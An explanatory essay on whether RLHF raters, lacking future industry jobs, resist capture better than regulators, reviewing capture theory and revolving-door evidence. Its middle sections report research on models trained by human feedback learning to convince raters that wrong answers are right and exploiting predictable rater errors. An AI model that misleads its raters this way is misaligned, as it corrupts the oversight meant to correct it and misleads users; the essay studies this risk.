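# Paid AI raters and the revolving door: does the lack of future industry jobs protect human feedback from capture?

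## Regulators, raters and the argument that compares them

AI developers train language models partly on the judgements of raters, people who compare or score a model's outputs. The developer then adjusts the model to produce more of what the raters favoured. Raters are usually contractors who work through a data company. Like regulators, they judge something whose owner would profit from a lenient verdict. Regulators sometimes end up serving the industry they oversee, and a familiar explanation is that many of them hope to work in it later. Raters have little hope of such a job. This may make their feedback harder to corrupt, or it may make little difference because job prospects were never a major source of corruption.

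### Regulatory capture and its channels

Regulatory capture is the process by which an overseer comes to serve the interests of those it oversees. George Stigler of the University of Chicago established the idea in economics. In his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, he rejected the view that regulation exists mainly to protect the public. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the regulation works primarily for that industry's benefit. One of his examples is trucking in the early 1930s, when trucks had begun to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck a payload of 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never used the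 phrase "regulatory capture".

Later writers defined capture differently, and the differences matter for raters. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006), a review of the economic literature, gives a broad and a narrow definition, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article on technology legislation, quotes both. Broadly, capture is any process through which special interests affect what the state does. Narrowly, it is the process by which a regulated monopoly comes to manipulate the agency that is supposed to control it.

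Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture more strictly. The industry must repeatedly or consistently turn regulation away from the public interest through its own "intent and action", so an agency that favours the industry by mistake is not captured. They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than no regulation would. Under strong capture, the public would do better to abolish the rules or start again. The same scale suits human feedback, since ratings that lean somewhat toward the wrong outputs may still be better than none.

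Industry influences regulators through several channels. The best known is the revolving door, in which people move between a regulator and the industry, and the prospect of an industry job gives officials a reason to be lenient. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) observe in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that this can work without an explicit bargain, because both sides can learn from past behaviour how the industry rewards leniency. Another channel is direct payment, which includes bribes, gifts and campaign money. A third is shared identity, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) describe in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, drawing on earlier work. Officials tend to adopt the positions of people they see as members of their own group. Regulators can also depend on the industry for information about itself, which lets the industry choose what to disclose.

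Jobs and payments are incentive channels, which change what the overseer stands to gain or lose. Control of information is a form of epistemic influence, which changes what the overseer believes without changing the payoffs. Shared identity also needs no payoff. *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) describes material self-interest as the driving force in traditional capture theory and argues that the theory is incomplete without these other routes. An article in ProMarket, an economics publication, similarly distinguishes the "acquisition" of regulators with money and other resources, which it credits to Stigler, from "epistemological capture", which works through control of the information around them.

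### How ratings train a model

The standard method for training a model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) lists preparing a model that can follow instructions as the first step. The steps that involve raters come after that.

1. Raters compare outputs. A rater reads a prompt and two answers from the model, and picks the better one.
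2. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices. It assigns each answer a number, the reward.
3. The developer trains the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

One of Lambert's examples can serve as a comparison. A user is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. Answer A says they will be fine, should practise the slides, and should stop overthinking it. Answer B says the panic is a normal reaction, then suggests doing one practice run, choosing one or two points to get across, and getting some rest. Suppose the rater picks B.

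The reward model turns many such choices into scores, usually by way of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names as the common choice. If the two answers have scores a and b, the predicted probability that a rater prefers B is

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + exp(a − b)).

Equal scores give B a predicted 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to about 73 per cent, and a three-point lead to about 95. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' choices. The formula does not include a rater's reason for choosing B, which might have been better advice, a kinder tone or greater length.

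*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for three things that are easy to confuse: what the developer truly wants, such as a correct answer; what a rater approves, often under time pressure; and the reward model's score, which imitates the rater's approval because asking a person about every output would cost too much. The reward model tends to inherit the raters' weaknesses. Lambert therefore calls the reward a proxy at best and warns that training can over-optimize it. The resulting harm depends partly on optimization pressure, which is how strongly training pushes the model toward outputs with a high reward.

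RLHF is now only one part of how developers finish a model. Lambert also describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits tasks such as mathematics where a program can check the result. Human ratings matter most for tone, style and other qualities that a program cannot check in this way, so any argument about captured raters applies only to the part of training that still depends on their judgement.

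### Who stands where

In the comparison with regulation, the model being trained corresponds to the regulated firm and the rater to the regulator. The rater judges the model's outputs, and approval shapes what the model becomes. Users, and the wider public whom the outputs affect, correspond to the public that regulation should protect.

The developer has no exact counterpart in regulation. Dal Bó's review analyses capture with a three-tier model, which usually has a legislature at the top, an agency in the middle and a firm at the bottom. The legislature relies on the agency because it cannot observe the firm well, and capture is a deal between the agency and the firm against the legislature's interests. A developer sits in the top tier, since it appoints the raters (directly or through a data company), writes their instructions and pays for their work. It also owns the bottom tier and profits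 from it, so the nearest match in Stigler's account would be a legislature that held all the shares in the railway.

The model is an imperfect stand-in for the firm as well. A railway's managers want a favourable ruling and can plan to get one, whereas training strengthens whatever tendencies in a model's outputs score well, even if the model plans nothing. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) concludes that nobody can rule out AI systems learning to manipulate people without their designers intending it. Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, a process with no intent behind it would not count as capture. The comparison holds only in a functional sense, where the model's "interest" is a high reward and it has captured its raters if their judgements come to systematically favour outputs they ought to reject.

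Capture by the developer would instead mean that ratings serve the company's commercial interest at the expense of users or the public, for instance because raters are instructed to prefer answers that keep people on the product longer. A rater who follows such instructions is doing the job as written and never had a public mandate to betray. The closest category in the literature is what Wei and colleagues call private regulator capture, in which an industry influences auditors, standards bodies and other private organizations with regulatory functions. The remedy they list is funding from outside the industry, but raters' pay comes from the developer.

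The AI paper *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) uses "regulatory capture" in a different sense. It applies the phrase to a reinforcement learning system that comes to dominate a public domain, so that independent agencies lose authority to it and have reason to redesign the domain around what the system measures. The overseers in that case are public bodies facing a deployed system, not contractors rating a model still in training.

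### The argument from missing careers

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument for raters runs:

1. The prospect of a job in the industry is a main channel through which industries capture regulators.
2. Raters lack that prospect.
3. Developers can rotate raters between tasks, screen them, and replace those whose judgement slips.
4. So human feedback is harder to capture than regulatory oversight.

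Economic theory gives the opening premise some support. In De Chiara and Schwarz's model, closing the revolving door can solve the problem of capture, though they warn that this has other drawbacks. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts about how AI companies influence policy. The four most common answers were agenda-setting (15 interviews), lobbying and other direct advocacy (13), influencing academics (10) and managing information (9). The revolving door was not among them. But experts can report only what they notice, and an unspoken job offer is hard to notice, so these interviews count only modestly against the premise and are weaker evidence than studies of regulators' careers.

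The premise that raters lack future industry jobs looks plausible for contractors on short tasks, although their working conditions give them other things to lose. How much it matters depends on whether the concern is capture by the model or by its developer. A model under training has no jobs to offer, so the revolving door is not a risk there unless the developer rewards raters for favouring the model's outputs. The developer already pays raters, so it could influence them even without the prospect of a future job.

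Rotating and replacing raters protects against capture by the model, because a developer that wants accurate ratings can drop a rater who has grown careless or credulous. It doesn't protect against capture by the developer, which can use the same power to keep the raters whose judgements suit it. Few regulated firms can dismiss their inspector. Besides a change in a commission's political support, Stigler proposed to "reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers". Raters meet that condition with respect to the model, which pays them nothing, but not with respect to the company that owns it.

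Even where the only concern is capture by the model, the conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that the remaining channels of capture are no stronger for raters than for regulators. This is doubtful for dependence on information. A regulator can often demand documents, commission studies and hear from a firm's rivals. A rater with a few minutes to judge a difficult answer may have little to go on except the answer itself, including any reasons it contains for believing it is correct.

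### The reply from belief

The reply grants all three premises and denies that the conclusion follows.

1. RLHF rewards outputs according to predicted approval, whether or not they are correct.
2. Raters sometimes approve wrong outputs, and some kinds of wrong output win approval more often than others.
3. Training can therefore make a model better at producing wrong outputs that raters believe to be right.
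4. The raters gain nothing from their mistake, so the absence of job prospects does nothing to prevent it.

Wen and colleagues write that a model could learn to convince people it is right when it is wrong, in order to obtain higher rewards. They call this "U-Sophistry", with the U for "unintended", because no developer asks for it. They are writing about training, and the consequence for careers is an inference from their point. A model could learn this behavior even if no rater is corrupt, lazy or hoping to gain anything.

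Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, makes a more sweeping version of the argument, which the forum discussion *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* takes up. He holds that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns the errors along with the preferences. He also claims that perfectly maximizing the rewards people assign would kill them. The reply depends on the errors having a pattern, but not on that forecast. A developer could average out random mistakes by collecting more ratings, but errors that raters tend to make in the same direction stay in the average, and the system can learn to exploit them.

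The conclusion as stated is that raters are harder to capture than regulators, so the reply cannot refute it merely by showing that raters' beliefs can be influenced. That would refute only the stronger claim that raters are safe from capture. Regulators' beliefs can be influenced too. Kwak cites the view that an agency acting in good faith can slip into capture because it relies on the industry's information and cannot examine it sceptically. If raters and regulators are equally exposed to this influence, and only regulators are exposed to job offers, then raters remain harder to capture. The reply defeats the comparative claim only if influence over belief is considerably stronger in RLHF than in regulation. There is some reason to expect this, because a lobbyist can try a limited number of arguments on an official, whereas training can test very large numbers of outputs against a reward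 model built to predict what raters will accept.

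## How the prospect of an industry job changes a regulator's decisions

The argument that a lack of future industry jobs protects raters from capture rests on the premise that job prospects are a main channel of regulatory capture. Economists have tested this premise on patent examiners, securities lawyers, bank regulators and credit analysts. In some of these groups, people were lenient toward the firms that later hired them, but in others, the people who left for industry had been stricter or more accurate than colleagues who stayed.

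### When leniency pays

Take an official who could overlook a problem at a firm that may one day offer them a job. In money terms, leniency pays when

added chance of the job × pay premium > expected penalty.

The added chance is how much leniency raises the official's probability of getting the job, since the official might get it anyway. The pay premium is how much more the official would earn over the years in the new job than by staying. The expected penalty is the probability that someone discovers the leniency, multiplied by the loss the official would then suffer.

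Suppose leniency raises an official's chance of getting an industry job by 5 percentage points, and the job is worth an extra $400,000. The expected gain is 0.05 × $400,000, or $20,000. If discovery would cost the official $150,000 in lost pay and promotions, a 10 per cent chance of discovery makes the expected penalty $15,000, which is less than the gain. At a 20 per cent chance, the expected penalty is $30,000, which is more than the gain. The calculation leaves out any dislike of breaking the rules, which would make leniency less attractive to the official.

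Regulators can also choose how lenient to be. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) models an official whose expected pay in industry rises with each bit of leniency, while the expected loss from being caught by a government watchdog rises faster and faster. The official stops when a little more leniency would add more to the expected loss than to the expected pay. This makes modest favours more likely than flagrant ones, and modest favours are hard to tell from honest judgement.

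Officials do sometimes make outright deals. Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force procurement official, received a nine-month jail sentence for inflating the price of a lease of Boeing aircraft before she went to work for Boeing (Emery and Faccio, 2025, *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*). De Chiara and Schwarz explain how the inequality can hold even without a deal.

The model has one firm that lasts indefinitely and a succession of officials who each serve briefly. The firm wants permission to make a product that may be unsafe, and an official who finds evidence of danger can report it or hide it. The firm would like to promise a job in return for silence, but no court would enforce such a promise, so an official has reason to doubt it. The firm solves this problem by publicly hiring officials who were lenient, which shows the next official that leniency is rewarded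 with a job. A bribe can't show this to later officials, because both sides have to hide it. The firm can explain a hire by saying it wanted the person's expertise.

In the model, this arrangement fails when a firm deals with the agency only once or cares little about the future, because the firm then gains nothing by keeping its implicit promise of a job, and officials know it. The revolving door is therefore most dangerous where the same firms deal with the same agency repeatedly. Whistleblower protections work against bribery but are of little use here, since there may be no conversation to report.

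### When strictness pays

The calculation so far assumes that leniency makes an official more likely to get the job. If the employer is hiring for skill, leniency may make the official less likely to get it. With the same figures, an official whose chance falls by 5 percentage points because of leniency gives up an expected $20,000, before counting any penalty.

According to the human-capital theory of the revolving door, the prospect of an industry job can lead officials to enforce the rules more aggressively. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, trace the theory to two models from 1995. In Yeon-Koo Che's model, officials can spend their time in government building technical expertise or connections. If industry hires for expertise, they build expertise and enforce the rules more aggressively. In David Salant's model, employers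 cannot observe skill directly, so officials enforce the rules hard to display it.

In Che's model, as De Chiara and Schwarz summarize it, the prospect of an industry job gives an official a reason to acquire expertise and, afterwards, a reason to favour the firm. Tolerating some collusion can be worthwhile if it leads officials to monitor firms more closely.

Zheng argues in *The revolving door* that officials may also try to expand the market for the services they will later sell. A lawyer who plans to defend companies against an agency benefits if the agency brings more cases, demands higher penalties and writes flexible or complicated rules that clients need help to understand. The human-capital theory, by contrast, treats the industry's needs as fixed and assumes that officials compete to meet them. Both theories predict tough enforcement, so evidence of tough enforcement does not by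 itself show that the public was better off.

### Officials who went easy on likely employers

The most detailed evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) matched more than a million patent applications to the examiners who decided them, then traced which examiners left to work for the firms that had filed the applications. Nearly all of these were law firms that obtain patents for inventors.

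Patents suit such a study because the patent office sorts applications by narrow technical field and then assigns them more or less at random among the examiners in that field. An examiner therefore cannot make a favoured firm look good by choosing its easiest applications. The examiner and the firm do see each other's names on the paperwork.

Patent examiners who left for private practice had granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to the firms that hired them than to other firms. This is a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points in the grant rate, which is 63 per cent across all applications. The difference remained when Tabakovic and Wollmann compared the same examiner's decisions across firms and accounted for some firms being more successful with every examiner.

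This could still have an innocent explanation. An examiner might happen to receive good applications from a firm, think well of it, and apply for a job there. Several further results make this less likely:

- Examiners also favoured firms that never hired them but had offices near the one that did. With the tightest controls, firms in the same postal district had a grant rate 5.0 percentage points higher, against 8.5 points for the eventual employer.
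- The favour was larger in years when firms were hiring many examiners. About three times as many moved in a strong year such as 2005 as in a weak one such as 2009.
- Examiners who later left also granted more patents to firms near their old university, where they were more likely to end up working. Those who stayed at the office showed no such pattern.
- Patents that went to an examiner's future employer later received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from other patents, which suggests that the examiner had applied a lower standard.

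The results are consistent with an official who tries to please several possible employers without knowing which will have a vacancy, and they could arise without any agreement between the official and a firm. In an article by Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Wollmann doubts that firms call new examiners with offers and suggests that examiners pick up a prevailing norm of keeping their careers in mind.

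The money at stake is moderate. After two years an examiner earns about $75,000 to $104,000, including incentive pay, while a newly hired patent attorney can make $160,000, though that job requires a law degree. For an examiner at the top of that range, the difference is about $56,000 a year, which would take about seven years to add up to the $400,000 in the example above. In a shorter summary of their work, Tabakovic and Wollmann argue that because the pay gap is narrow, their results probably understate the problem in other industries. On the other hand, examiners who later left for private practice handled only 7 per cent of the applications.

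Studies that work backwards from job moves observe only the people who moved. Those people's decisions may have attracted the offers, or firms and officials with similar views may tend to find each other. Kalmenovitz and colleagues avoided this problem by looking for signs that people still in government hoped to move to industry. Federal law restricts senior employees for a year after they leave and defines "senior" by salary. In 2021 the threshold was $172,400, so anyone who hoped to move soon had a reason to earn slightly less than that.

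In payroll records for 22 million federal employees, they found an unusual cluster of salaries just under the threshold at 33 of 166 agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets. They estimate that about half the staff at these agencies respond to the incentive, and that the marginal employee gives up roughly $6,400 a year to stay below the threshold. The estimate is based on salaries near the threshold, and only 4.3 per cent of employees at these agencies were ever within $5,000 below it, so we can infer little from it about junior staff. The case that the cluster is deliberate is still persuasive, because the SEC was exempt from the restriction until 2014 and the cluster appeared there only after the exemption ended.

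Staying below a salary threshold harms nobody, so it matters more whether these people also regulate differently. Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared SEC enforcement attorneys who earned up to $5,000 more or less than the threshold between 2010 and 2017. Before the restriction took effect, the two groups enforced the rules to a similar extent. Afterwards, the attorneys above the threshold, whose industry prospects had become less valuable, increased their enforcement relative to those below. They brought more fraud cases and more cases that the defendant contested. We would expect this if the prospect of an industry job had been holding them back.

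Some of the difference, however, could reflect who still earned more than the threshold, and not different behaviour. The share of these attorneys who earned less than the threshold rose from 64 per cent before the change to 94 per cent after it, and the few who remained above it may have been those who cared least about leaving or most about enforcement.

Credit analysts provide a private-sector parallel. They work for agencies such as Moody's, which grade the risk that a borrower will fail to repay, and some later join companies they graded. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies and found that they had inflated the ratings of their future employers before switching jobs, but not those of the other firms they covered. According to Chicago Booth, the inflation averaged 0.18 to 0.23 of a step on the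 rating scale, which is equivalent to raising about one rating in five by a full step.

### Officials who were stricter or more accurate

Evidence from the SEC's trial lawyers seems to count against the capture theory. deHaan and colleagues studied 336 of them across 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts, filed between 1990 and 2007. Thirty-one per cent of the lawyers later joined private law firms. The researchers measured how aggressively a lawyer had pursued a case by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors brought parallel criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the chief executive personally.

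In cases that involved damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had obtained more than those who did not. The results were clearest for lawyers who joined firms that often defend clients against the SEC. These firms had the most to gain from a sympathetic lawyer inside the agency, yet they had hired its tougher lawyers. Compared with lawyers who joined a firm with a middling amount of such work, those who joined one at the 75th percentile had obtained 28 per cent higher damages, and their cases were 6.8 per cent more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent more likely to include a charge against the chief executive.

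Some measures of enforcement were weaker, however, among Washington-based lawyers who later joined these specialist firms, and among those whose new firms already employed many former SEC staff. Contacts inside the agency are probably worth more in both situations, and an official valued mainly for contacts has less reason to show toughness.

A larger problem is that the study covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to do a firm a favour might have let an investigation lapse before that point, and the SEC does not publish data on companies that it investigated but did not charge. deHaan and colleagues tried to get around this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which a lawyer would find hard to drop quietly, and found no sign of leniency there either. Hayes (2015) still concludes in *Discussion of “The revolving door and the SEC’s enforcement outcomes”*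 that the study's limitations are too great for meaningful conclusions. That seems too severe, because the study is good evidence that law firms don't systematically reward weak prosecution, even though it provides little evidence about which companies escape prosecution altogether.

The findings on banking are less direct. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected 34,064 online CVs of people who had worked for a US bank regulator. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, and more people joined the regulators as well. Lucca and colleagues reasoned that fewer would leave at such times if banks rewarded leniency. Their explanation is "regulatory schooling", in which people learn the rules in government and then sell that knowledge. On this account, the risk is that regulators make the rules needlessly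 complex, because complexity makes their knowledge more valuable.

But these are totals for states and years, so they cannot show whether the individuals who left had been strict. A bank facing heavy enforcement may hire a lenient regulator simply because it needs someone who understands the agency. Lucca and colleagues themselves describe the evidence as "naïve to some extent". Pathe (2014), in *Why regulators should go to work on Wall Street*, also questions the data because the most senior people may not keep up a profile on a networking site.

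The best evidence that a job prospect can improve work comes from credit analysts, the same profession in which Cornaggia and colleagues found favouritism. In *The Job Rating Game*, Kempf (2019) linked the careers of 245 Moody's analysts to 24,406 ratings of securities issued from 2000 to 2009. She measured accuracy by how far Moody's later corrected a rating. A separate team at Moody's makes those corrections, so analysts could not use them to make their own records look better.

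Analysts whose accuracy was one standard deviation above average were 5.5 percentage points more likely to be hired by a prestigious investment bank. This is close to the 5 points in the worked example, but here the reward went to good work. To test whether the prospect itself made analysts more careful, Kempf compared the same analyst at times when the chance of a bank job was higher or lower, for instance because banks had begun to hire more people. A rise of one standard deviation in that chance improved accuracy by 38 to 44 per cent.

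Kempf also found favouritism. Optimism about one bank's deals made an analyst more likely to get a job at that bank, but optimistic ratings did not improve an analyst's chances with banks in general.

Duchin and Wang (2024), in *Between Boardrooms and the Beltway*, examined the heads of 50 US federal agencies. Agencies brought 53 per cent more enforcement actions a year when led by a "revolving-door regulator", someone who moves between government and the private sector. These agencies' rules also tended to be more complex, as the theories of Zheng and of Lucca and colleagues would predict. The comparison is partly based on whether regulators had worked in business before taking office, which may affect how they regulate even if they don't hope to return.

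Emery and Faccio used the careers of 420,153 people in top corporate positions to study firms' government contracts before and after they hired former officials. A firm's chance of winning a contract in a given year was 74 to 87 per cent higher after it appointed someone who had left an agency within the previous two years than it had been three or more years before the appointment. The chance was already 75 per cent higher in the year before the appointment, which could mean that officials were favouring firms in the hope of a job. But this early increase was no greater where officials had more power to grant favours, and a firm that has just won a contract may hire an official to help carry it out. Emery and Faccio therefore think that firms mainly want the official's knowledge.

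The public still pays for that knowledge. After such an appointment, firms were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and the price increases in those renegotiations were 24 per cent larger. This cost arises after the official moves to industry, so it would exist even if no official had been lenient while in office.

### Why the results differ

Zinnbauer's (2015) review, *The Vexing Issue of the Revolving Door*, found more studies reporting harm than reporting benefits or no harm. But counting studies does not resolve the disagreement, because they did not all make the same comparison. deHaan and colleagues compared lawyers who left with lawyers who stayed. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how the same examiner treated a future employer and everyone else. An official could be tougher than colleagues overall and still go a little easier on one firm, so both findings could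 be true of the same person. Kempf's analysts are close to this case, since they were accurate overall but could gain from favouring a particular bank.

The employers also had different interests. A firm that files patents makes money by getting them granted, so a lenient examiner helps it directly. When a law firm defends companies against the SEC, its clients pay any damages, and a reputation for tough enforcement may bring the firm more clients. An SEC lawyer can therefore impress a future employer by being severe without hurting that employer's profits. The risk of leniency is greatest where the official's decision directly affects the employer's profits and the employer can see who made it.

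Officials also differ in how much they can do for a firm. Patent examiners have wide discretion. A supervisor must approve their decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a rubber stamp, since supervisors have their own cases and a target for the group's output. It is less clear how much an SEC trial lawyer can do. deHaan and colleagues assume that these lawyers influence the outcome of a case, but could not observe whether any had used their discretion earlier, by dropping an investigation or pursuing only administrative charges. Discretion also helps explain the salary evidence. The agencies where Kalmenovitz and colleagues found salaries clustered below the threshold were more likely to be free to issue regulations without review by the White House budget office and to file their own lawsuits. Kalmenovitz and colleagues caution that they cannot tell whether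 independence encourages job-seeking or the other way round.

Finally, the people who move to industry are not a random sample of those who could. Lucca and colleagues found that better-educated bank regulators left sooner. If able people are both stricter and more likely to receive offers, those who leave will look tough even if the prospect of a job did not change their behaviour. Kempf's method goes furthest toward ruling this out because it follows the same analyst as the prospect of a job changes. deHaan and colleagues relied on rougher controls, such as whether a lawyer had an Ivy League law degree. They do point out that if ability alone explained the result, lawyers who left for other good firms would also have looked tough, and they did not.

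Wollmann suggests to Chicago Booth that another difference is that rating agencies can lose business if companies stop buying their reports, while a patent office faces no such pressure. This pressure may explain some of the accuracy Kempf found, but it cannot explain the SEC results, since the SEC is also a government agency.

The evidence suggests that job prospects can make officials lenient toward particular firms, especially where an official has wide discretion and a favour is easy to grant. There is no good evidence that they make officials lenient in general, which is the premise the argument for raters uses.

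### What closing the door removes

Governments usually respond to the revolving door with a temporary restriction called a cooling-off period. In the United States, according to the SEC's *Post-Employment Reference Guide* (2017), former federal employees who worked substantially on a specific matter, such as an investigation, may never try to influence the government about it on someone else's behalf. Those who earned above a salary threshold also may not contact their former agency about any matter for a year. They can still take a job with a regulated firm immediately and advise colleagues behind the scenes.

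The inequality shows why such rules have modest effects. Suppose the $400,000 premium consists of $40,000 a year for ten years. A rule that eliminated the first year's premium would still leave $360,000, and the expected gain from leniency would fall only from $20,000 to $18,000. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also find modest effects using a model fitted to their payroll data. They estimate that extending the one-year restriction to two years would reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent, while abolishing it would raise leniency by 1.7 per cent and recruitment by 0.2 per cent. The effects are small partly because employees can avoid the rule by keeping their salaries down, and a longer restriction gives them more reason to do so.

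Earlier studies also found mixed results. Revolving-door restrictions on the commissioners who regulate electricity companies lowered industrial prices for a while but left household prices unchanged, and the commissioners served shorter terms. A one-year ban on lobbying by some congressional staff reduced the share who became lobbyists but increased demand for staff whom the ban did not cover.

Another remedy is to pay officials more, which shrinks the premium an industry job offers. *Conscientious regulation and post-regulatory employment restrictions* (1997) treats public pay and cooling-off periods as tools that a legislature can combine, depending on whether it would rather raise taxes or restrict former officials' work. De Chiara and Schwarz propose banning the move to industry only for officials who reported no evidence against the firm. Officials could then still get a job after exposing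 a problem, but not after hiding one. But the ban would also apply to honest officials who found nothing wrong. If the firm can influence how safe its product is, it may also invest too little in safety so that it can hire officials more often.

A narrower ban could cover only jobs at firms that an analyst has recently rated. It would remove the reward for favouring those firms but leave analysts a reason to impress other banks. Kempf expects a broad ban to reduce analysts' effort more than a narrow one, and wants policymakers to weigh that loss against the benefit of less capture. She warns that banning all moves to investment banks without also changing analysts' pay could make ratings worse.

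A complete and permanent ban on industry jobs would reduce the premium to zero, and with it any gain from leniency. It would also remove what officials could earn from a reputation for care, which in Kempf's data was a strong reason to be accurate. The argument assumes that most raters never had the prospect of an industry job. If so, they start without either motive, and something else has to make them diligent.

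## How regulators are influenced without a job offer

An official who plans to spend a whole career in government can still decide in an industry's favour. Officials may come to see questions the way the industry does, or rely on the industry's information because gathering their own would cost too much. Both can happen without any hope of an industry job, so closing the revolving door doesn't prevent them.

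### Cultural capture

In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a California resident, sued Citibank over her credit card late fees. While the case was in the courts, the main regulator of US national banks proposed a rule that counted late fees as interest. Under federal law this meant Citibank had to obey only the rules of South Dakota, where it had based its credit card business. Twenty-five states supported Smiley, but the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator and Citibank won.

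Kwak opens his account of cultural capture with this case because it doesn't require a corrupt regulator. There was a respectable argument that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules would make credit cheaper. Kwak thinks financial regulators faced with two plausible arguments so often accepted the industry's because they and the industry shared certain unstated understandings about the world. He thinks officials are more likely to adopt a position when it comes from people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, or people in their social networks. A lawyer for an investment bank might have all three advantages if she went to the same law school as the official, earns several times as much, and sends her children to school with the official's.

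Kwak supports each mechanism with experiments and field studies from psychology and economics:

- **Identity.** Trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than other trainees, although the army had formed the platoons at random.
- **Status.** Experimenters labelled some players "stars", supposedly for their results in a trivia quiz but in effect at random. Other players then offered the stars more money in a bargaining game.
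- **Relationships.** A supermarket cashier's speed depended on how productive the cashiers sitting behind her were, since they could watch her work. The effect disappeared if their shifts seldom overlapped.

None of these people were regulators, and an official who has months to decide and must publish reasons may be harder to sway than a player in a short game. But Kwak expects the effects to be strongest on complex questions, where officials who cannot settle a dispute on its merits rely instead on how much they trust the people arguing.

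These pressures need not favour industry. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), whose recruits often arrive with strong views about protecting the environment. In banking, no federal agency had consumer protection as its primary task until Congress created one in 2010. When staff of the new consumer bureau visited a large financial institution that year, an official from an older banking agency told an executive who had mistaken the official for one of the bureau's staff, "No, I'm one of you."

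### A survey of Dutch supervisors

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), in *I just cannot get you out of my head*, tried to measure how common such loyalties are and whether they affect people's work, which anecdotes like this one cannot show. They sent an anonymous survey to the staff who supervise financial firms at the Dutch central bank and the Dutch market conduct authority, and analysed 254 responses.

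Supervisors rated their agreement with six statements about how closely they identified with the financial sector, on a scale from 1 to 7. One was "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult", and another was about whether they said "we" or "they" when talking about the sector. The average score was 3.22, on the disagreeing side of the midpoint of 4. Supervisors who had worked longer in the sector identified with it more, but the link was modest. An extra 6.4 years (one standard deviation) was associated with a 0.18 standard deviation increase in identification.

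Stronger identification in turn predicted worse performance. With other factors held constant, supervisors who scored one standard deviation higher on identification scored 0.17 standard deviations lower on performance. Because the survey was anonymous, Veltrop and de Haan could not obtain ratings from managers, so they asked supervisors to guess how their boss would rate them. The average guess was 6.06 out of 7, and the guesses correlated only weakly (0.17) with the supervisors' formal yearly evaluations. The ratings also covered whether supervisors completed their duties, not whether they were lenient toward banks. A lenient supervisor could score higher than a strict one, so the result is at best weak evidence of capture.

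The negative link between identifying with the sector and performance also depends on statistical adjustment. The raw correlation was only −0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. The link appeared in a regression that also included professional identity, meaning how strongly people identified with being a supervisor. People who identified with the sector tended to identify with their profession too, and those who identified with their profession tended to perform better, which could have hidden the harm in the raw correlation. This explanation is reasonable, but a link that appears only after adjustment deserves less confidence than one visible in the raw data.

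Professional identity may also offer some protection. The regression implies that identification with the sector had a coefficient of about −0.37 among supervisors with a weak professional identity (one standard deviation below average) and about −0.03 among those with a strong one. Veltrop and de Haan therefore recommend training courses and professional associations that strengthen supervisors' sense of their own role.

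They are sceptical of rotating staff, a measure meant to stop supervisors from growing too close to the industry over time. They report no sign that identification with the sector depended on how long people had worked as supervisors, although their own regression shows that longer-serving supervisors identified with it slightly more. Total years at an agency are also a poor test of rotation, because rotation limits how long an official deals with the same firms, which the survey did not measure.

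### Too much information

An official who feels no loyalty to an industry may still depend on it for facts. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this can happen even when the industry hides nothing. US agencies must consider all the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and the law doesn't limit how long or technical the comments can be. Appeal courts, however, limit the number of pages in a brief and even restrict the font size. Wagner calls the lack of such limits in rulemaking "filter failure". A firm that submits thousands of pages leaves the work of reading them to the agency.

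Information capture occurs when a participant gains control of a decision by supplying excessive information. Letters, calls, meetings and formal comments take up the time that staff need to develop their own view. The volume also makes it harder for environmental and consumer groups to take part, because they have less money and fewer experts. When these groups drop out, the agency loses the people who would have pointed out which of the industry's claims were weak or irrelevant. The record becomes one-sided, and the agency faces the threat of a lawsuit mainly from the industry that wrote most of it.

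The imbalance can be large. Kwak reports that in early 2011, as US agencies were writing detailed rules for new financial legislation, the chair of the derivatives regulator estimated that more than 90 per cent of its 475 recent meetings had been with large institutions or corporations.

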